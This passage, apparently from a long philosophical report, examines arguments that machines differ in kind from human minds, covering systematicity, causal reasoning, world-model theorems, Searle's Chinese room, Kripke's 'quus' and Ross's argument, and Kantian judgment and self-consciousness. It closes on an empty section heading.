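A machine's bias can also be changed. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes changing the design of language models step by step until they better separate possible from impossible languages. If that works, the difference was between particular designs, not a difference in kind between people and machines. Chomsky will have a better case that human language depends on something these networks lack if it fails. Even then, the ability to learn languages that people can't would not make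 a machine less intelligent.

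## Recombining ideas and reasoning about causes

Chomsky complains that neural networks learn too freely, while other critics say they learn piecemeal, so a network may learn one idea without the closely related ideas a person would learn with it.

### John loves Mary

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this feature of language and thought systematicity. In their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they used it to argue against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a neural network.

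Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this, because they build sentences from parts. "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, so either can go on either side of "loves". People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts are also built from parts that can be rearranged. They called this system of parts a language of thought.

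A network might instead have one unit for "John as lover" and another for "Mary as loved". These units are no more closely related to "Mary as lover" than to "has a handle", so the network could easily represent "John loves Mary" without being able to represent "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn object that networks don't guarantee systematicity, whereas a system that builds its thoughts from parts has it automatically.

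This argument has an advantage over Lucas's because it doesn't need an ideal thinker with unlimited memory. But it doesn't separate people from machines in general, since an ordinary computer program that manipulates symbols is systematic by design. Fodor and Pylyshyn also expected animals to be systematic. On their view, an animal that can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger.

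*Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma this argument poses for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematicity, connectionism is an inadequate theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, connectionism is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory and only describes its physical implementation, in Marr's terms. This second outcome would disappoint a connectionist, but it would not count against a machine, because a network that implemented a language of thought would have the capacity that critics say networks lack.

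The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a network can combine parts without storing them side by side. In a small version of his method, the pair (1, 2) stands for John and (3, 1) for Mary. To represent "a loves b", the network stores the sum a + b and the difference a − b:

| Thought | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (4, 3) | (−2, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (4, 3) | (2, −1) |

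Each stored number depends on both people, so none stands for John alone. But adding the two pairs and halving the result gives the lover, which for the first thought is (1, 2), or John. Subtracting them and halving the result gives the person loved. A network that can store one of these thoughts can store the other.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that John's pair is not present in the stored numbers, so the pair can't explain what the network does with them. That seems too strict, because the network can turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" by changing the signs of the difference, which uses the structure of the thought without first extracting its parts. Their better objection was that a designer could just as easily have chosen a scheme without this symmetry. Experiments would have to show whether a network would acquire systematicity through training.

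### Learning to recombine

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) compared people with a trained network on a small made-up language. The 25 people saw examples in which "dax" meant a red circle, "lug" a blue one, and "lug fep" three blue ones, so "fep" meant "three times". "Zup" appeared only by itself, as a yellow circle. The participants then had to respond to new combinations such as "zup fep", which meant three yellow circles, and they produced exactly the right sequence about 80% of the time.

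Lake and Baroni trained the network, a standard transformer, on a long series of such languages, changing what the words meant each time. It therefore had to work out the meanings from the examples in its input instead of memorising them. On the test it did about as well as the people. Some of this similarity was built in, because the training answers included mistakes of the kinds people make. Of the seven models Lake and Baroni compared, those that followed explicit rules were perfectly systematic but too rigid to match people, and other networks were flexible but unsystematic. Only their training method produced both qualities.

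In ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, Baroni gives the example of a network that knows "twice", has just met the verb "to tiktok", and can understand "to tiktok twice" at once. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar result with colours and animals. After practice on many related tasks, a network could handle combinations missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind were grouped together than when they were mixed.

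So the design of a transformer does not prevent systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that nothing guaranteed it, since Lake and Baroni's network needed special training and did not generalise to kinds of combination missing from that training. That is a fair point about theories of the human mind, but it matters less for comparing humans with machines, because a machine can acquire a capacity through training.

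Devitt reported for New York University in 2023 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did worse on Lake and Baroni's test than both the people and the specially trained network. Those models are long out of date. The nearest recent equivalent is Humanity's First Exam, on which even the best models of late 2026 sometimes answered one question correctly but missed a very similar one, mostly when pictures were involved. In formal mathematics, where a single misapplied definition makes Lean reject a proof, models have combined definitions correctly over millions of lines. Lean's error messages helped them, but a system that had only memorised phrases could not have used those messages.

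### Seeing, doing and imagining

A system might be able to recombine everything it has learned and still know nothing about causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about causes into three levels:

| Level | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
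| Counterfactual | Imagining | My headache has gone. Would it have gone without the aspirin? |

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use a simple example to show why the levels differ. Suppose a hospital's records divide patients equally into four groups: treated and recovered, treated and not recovered, untreated and recovered, and untreated and not recovered. Half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recovered, so treatment and recovery are uncorrelated.

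One explanation is that the treatment does nothing. Whether a patient gets it depends on one coin toss, and whether the patient recovers depends on another. But there might instead be four equally common types of patient:

| Type | What the records show | What would happen if treated |
|---|---|---|
| A | Treated, did not recover | Would not recover |
| B | Untreated, did not recover | Would recover |
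| C | Untreated, recovered | Would recover |
| D | Treated, recovered | Would recover |

The records are the same in both cases. But if the hospital treated everyone, half the patients would recover under the first explanation and three quarters under the second, because the treatment would cure type B patients, who never get it in ordinary practice. An experiment that assigned the treatment at random would show which explanation is right, but collecting more records would not.

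Experiments have limits too. Suppose the recovery rate in a large trial is one half both with the treatment and without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may cure a quarter of patients and keep another quarter from recovering. If it does nothing, a treated patient who failed to recover would not have recovered without it either. In the second case, there is an even chance that this patient would have recovered without it. We can't learn which is true from the trial, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

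Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such cases are typical (the causal hierarchy theorem). For almost any system of causes, even complete information at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. "Almost any" means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. Unlike the limits on a transformer's single pass, this limit can't be overcome with more time or memory.

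The theorem is compatible with learning about causes from observation. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that observations are sometimes enough when combined with assumptions about what can affect what. For example, someone who knows that barometers don't control the weather can learn more from records of both. The theorem also applies to people, so a doctor with only the hospital's records could not tell the two explanations apart.

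### Are machines limited to correlations?

Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, argues that machines can't get beyond correlations. Because correlation is symmetric, it can't show whether A causes B or B causes A. To find out, someone has to change one and see what happens to the other. During a cholera epidemic in Victorian London, the physician John Snow noticed that households supplied by one water company had 315 deaths per 10,000, against 37 for another. He then closed a pump he suspected, and the epidemic ended. Fjelland thinks computers can't handle causes because they can't intervene in the world as Snow did.

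Fjelland draws on Pearl, but Pearl's criticism is narrower. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that systems cannot do if they learn only by association, and adds that causal modelling tools have accomplished them. Computers can run those tools, so the criticism applies to one way of building machines, not to machines in general.

Fjelland's own evidence is weak. He asked a chatbot called Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. It called the question dumb and couldn't explain why. But Mitsuku followed rules that people had written, so we can infer little from its failure about systems that learn from data.

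Language models learn from data, but their data include reports of interventions. A medical journal may report that researchers gave a drug to patients chosen at random and that more of them recovered. The model only observes the text, but the text contains the result of an experiment, so the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't confine the model to association. Most people learned that smoking causes lung cancer by reading or hearing about it, not by doing experiments. Repeating a known causal claim is easier than working out a new one. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) mentions that language models have scored well on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagree about whether the models really reason about causes.

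Machines can also act. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, at the level of intervention. A language model that changes one line of a program and reruns it to see whether the fault disappears uses the same method as Snow did with his pump. Its interventions may cover less of the world than a person's, but that is a difference in degree.

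Erik Larson, a computer scientist, makes a related argument about forming hypotheses. Someone who sees a flooded street on a dry day may guess that a pipe has burst. This is abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes Peirce calling it "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". According to the publisher's description of Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, AI finds patterns in data while people make conjectures, and nobody has any idea how to program a computer to make conjectures. In an article published by The Next Web (2021), Larson told TechTalks that networks designed to represent causes are only "variants of induction".

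As a review from the Independent Institute condenses it, the book argues that computers don't have human-level intelligence because such intelligence requires abduction and no one knows how to program abduction. This doesn't follow, because a machine may learn to do something that nobody knows how to program. Nobody could write complete rules for telling cats from dogs, as Fjelland himself points out, but networks learned to do it from examples.

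Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a better argument in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They say that language models only appear to reason abductively, because they learned from text in which people had already done the reasoning. This may well explain how a model arrives at a common diagnosis, but it is a poor explanation of the vortex in the Navier–Stokes solution, which no training text contained. The vortex is a new idea, although it is a mathematical construction rather than an explanation of something observed.

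Models can produce many hypotheses. In *GEAR* (2025), nine models generated 50,340 for 1,500 problems. They seem to be worse at using evidence than at producing hypotheses. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, 2026) found that models rarely revised their first hypothesis when new evidence arrived. When they could ask for information, their later requests were less often relevant than their earlier ones. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of the field, describes abduction in language models as still "at an early stage". These are weaknesses, but people also cling to their first ideas, so the results don't show a difference in kind between models and people.

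### What a successful agent must have learned

Behaviour can also be evidence of causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions through enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They judge the decisions by regret, which is how much worse they turn out on average than the best possible ones.

The idea behind the proof is that an agent's choices reveal what it takes the probabilities to be. Suppose that an agent decides whether to wear boots before it sees the garden path, and that boots are the better choice exactly when the path is more likely than not to be wet. Someone tells the agent that the path will get a soaking from a hose with probability q, and will otherwise be left alone. If p is the usual chance of a wet path, the chance is now q + (1 − q)p. An agent that always chooses well will switch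 to boots when this passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then

0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2

An experimenter can now repeat the questions twice, first telling the agent that someone has forced the garden sprinkler on, then that someone has forced it off. If the two values of p differ, the agent's choices contain the information that the sprinkler affects the path. Richens and Everitt extended this method to whole networks of causes, including causes the agent never observes directly.

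The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The agent must do well after every simple change to any part of the environment, and after random mixtures of such changes, although it is allowed to know what has changed. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the agent's decisions must not affect the environment. Even under these assumptions, the theorem has rare exceptions in which effects cancel exactly. If the agent does well but not perfectly, its choices yield an approximate model that may omit weak causes. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment.

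A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment can judge their risks well without retraining only if she knows how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that did equally well across enough such changes would have to know this too.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about agents that pursue many different goals in one environment. The agent sees the full state of the environment, which has finitely many states. It can get from any state to any other, it always has at least two possible actions, and the probability that an action leads to a given result never changes. For goals with up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability of some result, then the agent's choices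 determine an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, let P = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, so that the agent does at least half as well as possible. The estimate is then within 0.1 of the truth with goals of up to 101 steps, and within 0.01 with goals of up to 10,001 steps. So an agent that has some success at very long tasks must have learned a great deal about its environment, even if it often fails.

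This proof also uses choices. In one example, a robot faces a door that opens on 30% of pushes. The robot must choose between two goals for 100 pushes, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. A robot that chooses well will pick "more than r" when r is 29 or less, and "at most r" when r is 30 or more. The value of r at which it switches reveals the door's 30% rate.

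The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work, and Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the models the researchers recovered were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

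Under the two theorems, an agent needs different amounts of causal knowledge. An agent that pursues new goals in a fixed environment may need to know only that two things occur together. If it must also cope when someone changes one of them, it has to know which causes which.

These results weaken any sharp distinction between behaviour and capacity. If a system performs well enough across the required range, nobody can dismiss it as having learned only correlations, whatever it is made of. Performing well across that range is a capacity in this report's sense, because it includes what the system would do in cases nobody has tried. A test can sample the range and provide evidence that the assumptions hold, but no test has shown that a language model meets them in the real world, which is neither finite nor fixed.

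The theorems also don't show how an agent uses its information. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would contain a model of the environment in the same sense, so Block's objection still applies. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it.

Researchers have to look inside a system to find out how it uses a model. Richens and Everitt describe a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its internal activity contained a representation of the board, although the network had been trained only on lists of moves. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when the new position was unlike any in its training.

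## Symbols and meaning

Researchers say the Othello network represents the board, but its calculations would run the same way if the numbers in it stood for something else, or for nothing. Some philosophers think this is true of every computer. In their view, a machine handles symbols according to their shape, while a human thought is about something, such as a board, a hamburger or the number 57. Philosophers call this property "intentionality".

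Lucas and Penrose argued that people have a formal capacity that machines lack. The objection discussed here is instead that machines have only formal capacities.

### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responds to claims about a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers can infer that he didn't eat it, and Schank's program could also give answers that weren't stated in the story. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the stories. Searle used "strong AI" for the general view that a computer with the right program literally understands.

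Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him sheets of Chinese characters, and the book tells him which characters to pass back. He recognises the characters only by their shapes, which is all that "formal" means in his argument. Without his knowing it, the sheets contain stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly like this:

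1. If strong AI is true, there is a program that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program by hand without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle added a more general argument. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning they consist of rules for handling symbols by their form. Minds have semantics, meaning their contents are about things. Syntax is not enough for semantics, so no program is enough to give a system a mind. The Chinese room is his evidence that syntax is not enough.

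Block's lookup table showed that one kind of program could behave well without intelligence. Searle's argument covers every program, including language models, because a person could follow any program's rules without understanding what the symbols mean. Someone could in principle do a language model's calculations with pencil and paper. Searle denied only that running a program could ever be enough for thinking. He regarded brains as machines that think, and he allowed that an artificial brain, or a Martian with a different chemistry, might think too.

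### Three replies

The most common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of a system that includes the rule book, the stores of characters and the scrap paper, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which character meant "hamburger". He adds that, by the same reasoning, far too many things would count as understanding, since one can also describe a stomach as processing information.

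Searle assumes here that nothing inside him could understand Chinese unless he did. The philosopher Jack Copeland disagrees, pointing out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. The philosopher David Cole imagines asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle. Cole concludes that any understanding that running the program creates would belong to someone other than Searle, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence against it.

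None of this shows that the room understands Chinese. Searle fairly objects that its good answers can't prove it, because the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. But his own case now depends on how absurd it seems that a man and some paper could understand anything, and our sense of what is absurd may be unreliable for systems this large. To produce one token, Llama-3.1-405B does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its 405 billion weights. Working by hand at one operation a second, Searle would need about 26,000 years per token. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Waving a magnet does make such waves, but their frequency is far too low for us to see.

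Other critics concede that a computer shut in a room could not know what a hamburger is, and propose putting it in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle replies that this already abandons strong AI, because it requires causal connections with the world as well as a program. He also denies that these connections would produce understanding. If some of his sheets came from the camera and some of his answers moved the robot's legs, he would only be handling more shapes.

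Fodor replied that a man shuffling paper provides the wrong kind of connection between a symbol and a hamburger, which doesn't show that every kind is wrong. On theories like Fodor's, an internal state means "kiwi" if it has the right causal connection with kiwis, and nothing inside the system needs to know about the connection. Their proponents have yet to specify exactly which connections are right. But Searle's objection to the camera seems to apply to the eye as well, since the brain receives only nerve impulses and no neuron knows what caused them.

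Searle answers that brains have causal powers that programs lack. Some critics therefore asked him to consider a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. He replaced the computer with a network of water pipes, in which a man opens and closes valves that correspond to the connections between neurons. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, so copying the pattern of firing leaves out whatever in the brain produces understanding.

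The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your neurons one by one with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. You would go on talking just as you do now, but if Searle is right, you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle can't say when this would happen, because he doesn't specify which properties of neurons matter. He reasonably considers that a question for science, but until someone answers it, nobody can use his criterion to test a machine that isn't a copy of a brain.

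The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's general argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The parody shows that a running computer is more than the text of its program, just as a cake is more than its recipe. Searle could reply that a recipe specifies its ingredients, whereas the same program can run on silicon, water pipes or people. This difference matters if meaning depends on the material, as crumbliness depends on the ingredients, but not if meaning is like the validity of a proof, which is the same in ink or chalk.

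### Are relations between symbols enough?

William Rapaport, writing in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), agrees that computers only handle symbols but argues that meaning requires only a rich enough web of relations between symbols. By his definitions, syntax concerns relations within one system, and semantics concerns relations between two, such as words and the things they stand for. If we combine the two systems into one, the relations between them become relations within the larger system, and so count as syntax.

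The brain can connect the word "hamburger" with the sight of one by connecting the pattern of neurons that fire when you hear the word with the pattern that fire when you see a hamburger. A robot could connect its symbols for words with symbols from its camera in the same way. Rapaport combines two of the replies to Searle. The robot's senses provide the extra symbols, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, not to the man in the room.

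Rapaport illustrates the idea with a set of rules for strings of marks such as F₃(A₁, A₁). The marks look meaningless, but he thinks a reader could come to understand them just by getting used to handling them. He then reveals that F₃ means "if … then" and that the system is ordinary logic in an unfamiliar notation.

However, the same marks can have more than one interpretation. Rapaport says his marks could stand for either formulas of logic or situations in the world. Twelve points linked in a circle could represent the months of the year or the hours on a clock. Adding more relations leaves fewer possible interpretations, but making the points stand for months still seems to require something outside the web of relations. In a person or a robot, perception can provide this. But then the relations between symbols are enough only if some of the symbols have the right causes, which is close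 to Fodor's view. A model trained only on text has such causal connections indirectly, through the people who wrote the text, much as we are connected to Napoleon.

### Adding and "quadding"

Searle thought that the right kind of physical system could mean something. James Ross, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle, argued that for some kinds of thinking no physical system is enough. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, reasons as follows:

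1. Formal thinking, such as adding, is determinate. Someone who adds is following the rule for addition, and not some incompatible rule that has given the same answers so far.
2. No physical process is determinate between addition and every such rival.
3. So formal thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Here, unlike in Searle's argument, "formal" describes something that people have and machines lack.

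To show that physical processes are not determinate, Ross uses an example that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done fits both functions. 20 plus 30 is 50, and so is 20 quus 30. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if you have always meant quus by "plus", you should now answer 5. You could reply that you were taught to add the units, carry the one and then add the tens, but the sceptic can reinterpret "carry" and "add" in the same way. You have added numbers larger than 57, but there are always larger numbers you have never added, and the sceptic can use one of those instead.

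Ross applies this to machines. One of his rival functions agrees with addition for 10⁴⁰ years and then gives answers that are one too high, so the two would first differ after the expected end of the universe. According to Ross, looking inside the machine does not settle which function it computes either. Suppose a circuit gives 5 as the answer to 68 + 57. We would call it a broken adding machine, but it could equally be a working "quadding" machine. Kripke argued that the physical facts don't decide between these descriptions, because what counts as a fault depends on what the designer intended. Ross concludes that a machine "adds the way puppets walk", meaning that it only simulates addition.

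This is also a problem for the distinction between competence and performance. If we say that a small display hides a calculator's competence at multiplication, we have already assumed that multiplication is what the calculator does. Physical facts still rule out many rival functions. For example, a wider display would fix the calculator that works out each digit but not the one that uses a stored table, whatever their designers intended. But Ross's argument depends on functions that such facts don't rule out, which differ from multiplication only for numbers so large that the machine would wear out before handling them.

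### Do people add?

Brains are physical too, so if the argument shows that no machine adds, it also shows that no brain adds. Ross accepts this, but he is certain that people add, so he concludes that human thinking is not wholly a physical process. Someone who is certain that people are wholly physical can conclude instead that people don't add either, at least in Ross's strict sense. On this view, people only approximate addition, as a real door approximates a perfect rectangle.

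Ross calls the cost of this view "astronomical". In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Feser (2013) develops Ross's reasons into four objections. First, it is hard to believe that nobody has ever really added two numbers. Second, the sciences depend on mathematics and logic, which assume that people can perform such operations. Third, if our reasoning only approximates valid forms, none of our arguments is valid, including the arguments for this view. Fourth, to deny that we add, we must know exactly what adding is, which already requires a determinate thought.

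If that last objection works, the view refutes itself. But the objection assumes that knowing what addition is requires a thought that settles infinitely many cases on its own. Wein (2013), in *Purity of Form and Function*, sees no good reason to accept that logical thinking requires the "pure forms" Ross describes. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) suggests that the norms of language come from its social function. Kripke's own solution was also social. People count as meaning "plus" if their answers agree with those the community accepts, and teachers correct a child who answers 5. This explains how we can be right or wrong about ordinary sums without any immaterial thought. But it doesn't give Ross the determinacy he wants, because communities are finite too and will never do most of the possible sums.

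The philosopher Brian Leftow suggested that a thought's meaning might depend on the brain together with its physical surroundings. Feser answers that the brain and its surroundings are a larger physical system, and that we can still ask whether this system is adding or quadding.

An immaterial mind may not solve the problem either. Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes an immaterial thought a thought of plus and not of quus. Feser replies that Kripke's doubts apply to sensations and mental images, which Aristotle's followers regard as bodily, but not to the grasp of a concept. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain how grasping a concept rules out every rival interpretation. If Feser can say that some immaterial acts are determinate by nature, a materialist can say the same about some brain states. Ross's argument therefore separates people from machines only for those who already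 accept that human thought is more than physical.

### What researchers find inside language models

Interpretability researchers study what the activity inside a neural network represents, often by changing it and observing the effect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another determined its last digit, 5. Together they produced 95. Asked how it had reached the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported similar results for other models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025). Those models used many rough rules, such as favouring answers within a certain range, rather than a single general procedure or a table of memorised sums.

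These findings can't affect either of Ross's premises. His premise that adding is determinate is about human thought, and he holds that physical processes are indeterminate however closely we examine their mechanisms. But interpretability research can test the more modest claim that a model has a general procedure for adding. The 2025 studies count against this claim for the models and short sums they examined. They don't show that models differ from people, who also take shortcuts, such as solving 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1.

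Tests of behaviour can help here too. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, gave language models a rule for adding numbers one column at a time and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those answers had correct steps. With 35-digit numbers, its accuracy fell to 39%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero. Barman and colleagues conclude that models have not fully learned to apply a rule repeatedly to its own results.

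Accumulated small errors would explain much of Qwen's decline. If it had the same chance of a mistake at every digit, a score of 90% on five digits would fall to about 48% on 35 digits (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The same calculation predicts 25% for Llama, so its fall to zero needs another explanation. Neither result would matter to Ross, who says a person can make a mistake and still be adding. A perfect score could not answer Kripke's sceptic either, because any test is finite, as are the examples from which children learn to add.

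Other experiments are more relevant to Searle. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Claude also used many of the same features when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers could satisfactorily explain Claude's behaviour on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

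Barman and colleagues cite three studies from 2026 as evidence that models may learn "something close to a parameterized concept", a general pattern with places for particular values. In one of them, Dhruva Karkada and colleagues trace the arrangement of concepts inside models to symmetries in the statistics of language. For example, models arrange the months in a circle because how often two months occur together in text depends on how far apart they are in the year.

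Searle wrote that the part of him that handles Chinese would know only which squiggles follow which. The experiments show that this describes a language model poorly, because the model has internal states that correspond to places and months and affect its answers accordingly. If Fodor or Rapaport is right, these states have at least some of what meaning requires.

The experiments do not affect Searle's premise that programs are purely formal, because researchers describe everything they find as patterns of numbers. The experiments also can't refute his premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. Searle could do by hand the calculations that arrange the months in a circle without ever learning that they had anything to do with months. He later tied understanding to consciousness, which none of these experiments was designed to detect.

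## Judgment and self-consciousness

Even if the features for Texas inside Claude stand for Texas, it doesn't follow that Claude judges Austin to be the state's capital. A phrase book contains meaningful sentences but doesn't hold any of them to be true. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition think that people differ from machines because a person can take a thought to be true, or a rule to be right, and can answer for doing so. They use "form" for what makes an act the kind of act it is, so two beings may behave the same way yet perform different kinds of act.

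In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, including a child who would never notice an inflated one. He may do this because cheats lose customers, or because he thinks cheating is wrong. He charges the same price either way, but Kant says that in the first case he merely conforms to duty, while in the second he acts from it. More generally, Kant holds that everything in nature, such as a planet in orbit, works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its own idea of a law.

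Nagl (2022), in *Digital Technology*, applies Kant's ethics to computers. Algorithms carry out what Kant called imperatives of skill, which specify how to reach an end, whether or not that end is good. In Kant's example, a physician's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are of equal worth if both work. Nagl concludes that AI has instrumental rationality but lacks practical reason, the ability to judge the ends themselves.

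Kant thought freedom required more than inner representations. In *The Thinking Machine*, Lee (2026) recalls Kant's comparison with a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that seems to turn by itself once wound up. A being moved by ideas instead of springs would still be an automaton if earlier causes had fixed the order of its ideas. Lee thinks language models may be automata of this sort. A program could apply Kant's test for a moral rule by checking whether everyone could follow it, but the program would not have given itself that test.

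### The "I think"

Judgment also requires a kind of unity. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant wrote that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations. He meant that a sight or a thought is mine if I could recognise it as mine, not that people constantly think about themselves. Sorin Baiasu, in Kim and Schönecker's essay collection *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses the example of a house. If I see a window and you see a door, our two sights don't form anyone's experience of a house. One person must have both and be able to combine them as hers.

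Kant called this unity "apperception". Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, interprets it as a standpoint from which someone judges, and illustrates it with a food truck. A customer notices a dark sky, the smell of rain and a closing window. These impressions might simply follow one another in her mind, but to judge that the truck is closed, she has to treat them as evidence for a single claim, commit to it, and be ready to withdraw it if the window reopens. A cat may expect a meal when it hears a tin opener because food has followed that sound before, but in Rousse's view it cannot ask whether the sound is good evidence that food is coming.

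This kind of self-consciousness doesn't depend on looking inward. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window to answer. Rousse takes this point from the philosophers Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle. People normally settle what they believe by making up their minds, though they sometimes find out what they believe by watching themselves, as when someone discovers a prejudice they reject.

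### One more ability or a different kind of mind

*Additive Theories of Rationality* (Boyle, 2016) distinguishes two accounts of how reason fits with the rest of the mind. On an additive view, people perceive and want things much as other animals do, and also have a separate ability to reflect, which monitors and regulates their perceptions and desires. On a transformative view, which Boyle prefers, reason changes what perceiving and wanting are. A dog and its owner may both see a car coming, but on this view the owner's seeing it can, from the start, serve as her reason for stepping back.

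Boyle thinks additive views face two problems like those Descartes faced after separating mind from body. The first concerns interaction. If seeing the car is complete without reason, it is hard to explain how the sight could give the owner a reason rather than merely cause a response. The second concerns unity. If reason only supervised an animal's perceptions and desires, it would be unclear why the supervisor should call that animal "I" instead of "it".

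If an additive view is correct, a machine could match human perception, memory and planning, and lack only the supervisor. Engineers might try to add one, and some AI systems already use one model to check another's answers. Even if a true supervisor proved impossible to build, the difference in kind would be confined to that one ability. On the transformative view, the difference extends to the whole mind. Boyle writes in *Essentially Rational Animals* that rationality makes our minds "different in kind from the minds of nonrational animals". A machine without reason would then also lack human perception and desire, and adding a supervisor would not supply them.

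The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* comes close to the transformative view. It says that AI researchers understand intelligence functionally, often presuming that the mind's activities can be broken down into digital steps that machines can replicate. In a person, according to the note, intelligence belongs to the whole being, and "rational" includes willing, loving, choosing and desiring, along with the bodily functions they involve. It concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think. This follows from its fuller definition of thinking, so it won't persuade anyone who accepts only the functional one.

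The transformative view has trouble accounting for animal perception. *Transformative Theories of Rationality* argues that if animals don't perceive in precisely the sense people do, they don't perceive at all. Boyle can answer, with a distinction quoted in *The Intellectual Animal*, that human and animal perception are different species of the same genus, much as squares and circles are both shapes. However, *The Intellectual Animal* also notes that Boyle hasn't given a full account of the transformative view, so it remains unclear how reason changes perception.

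Boyle's contrast between people and other animals is also hard to apply to machines. A language model has no hunger or eyesight for reason to transform, and it learned from text that reasoning people wrote. The transformative view may explain how a rational mind differs from a nonrational one without showing which kind a machine has.

### Reckoning and judgment

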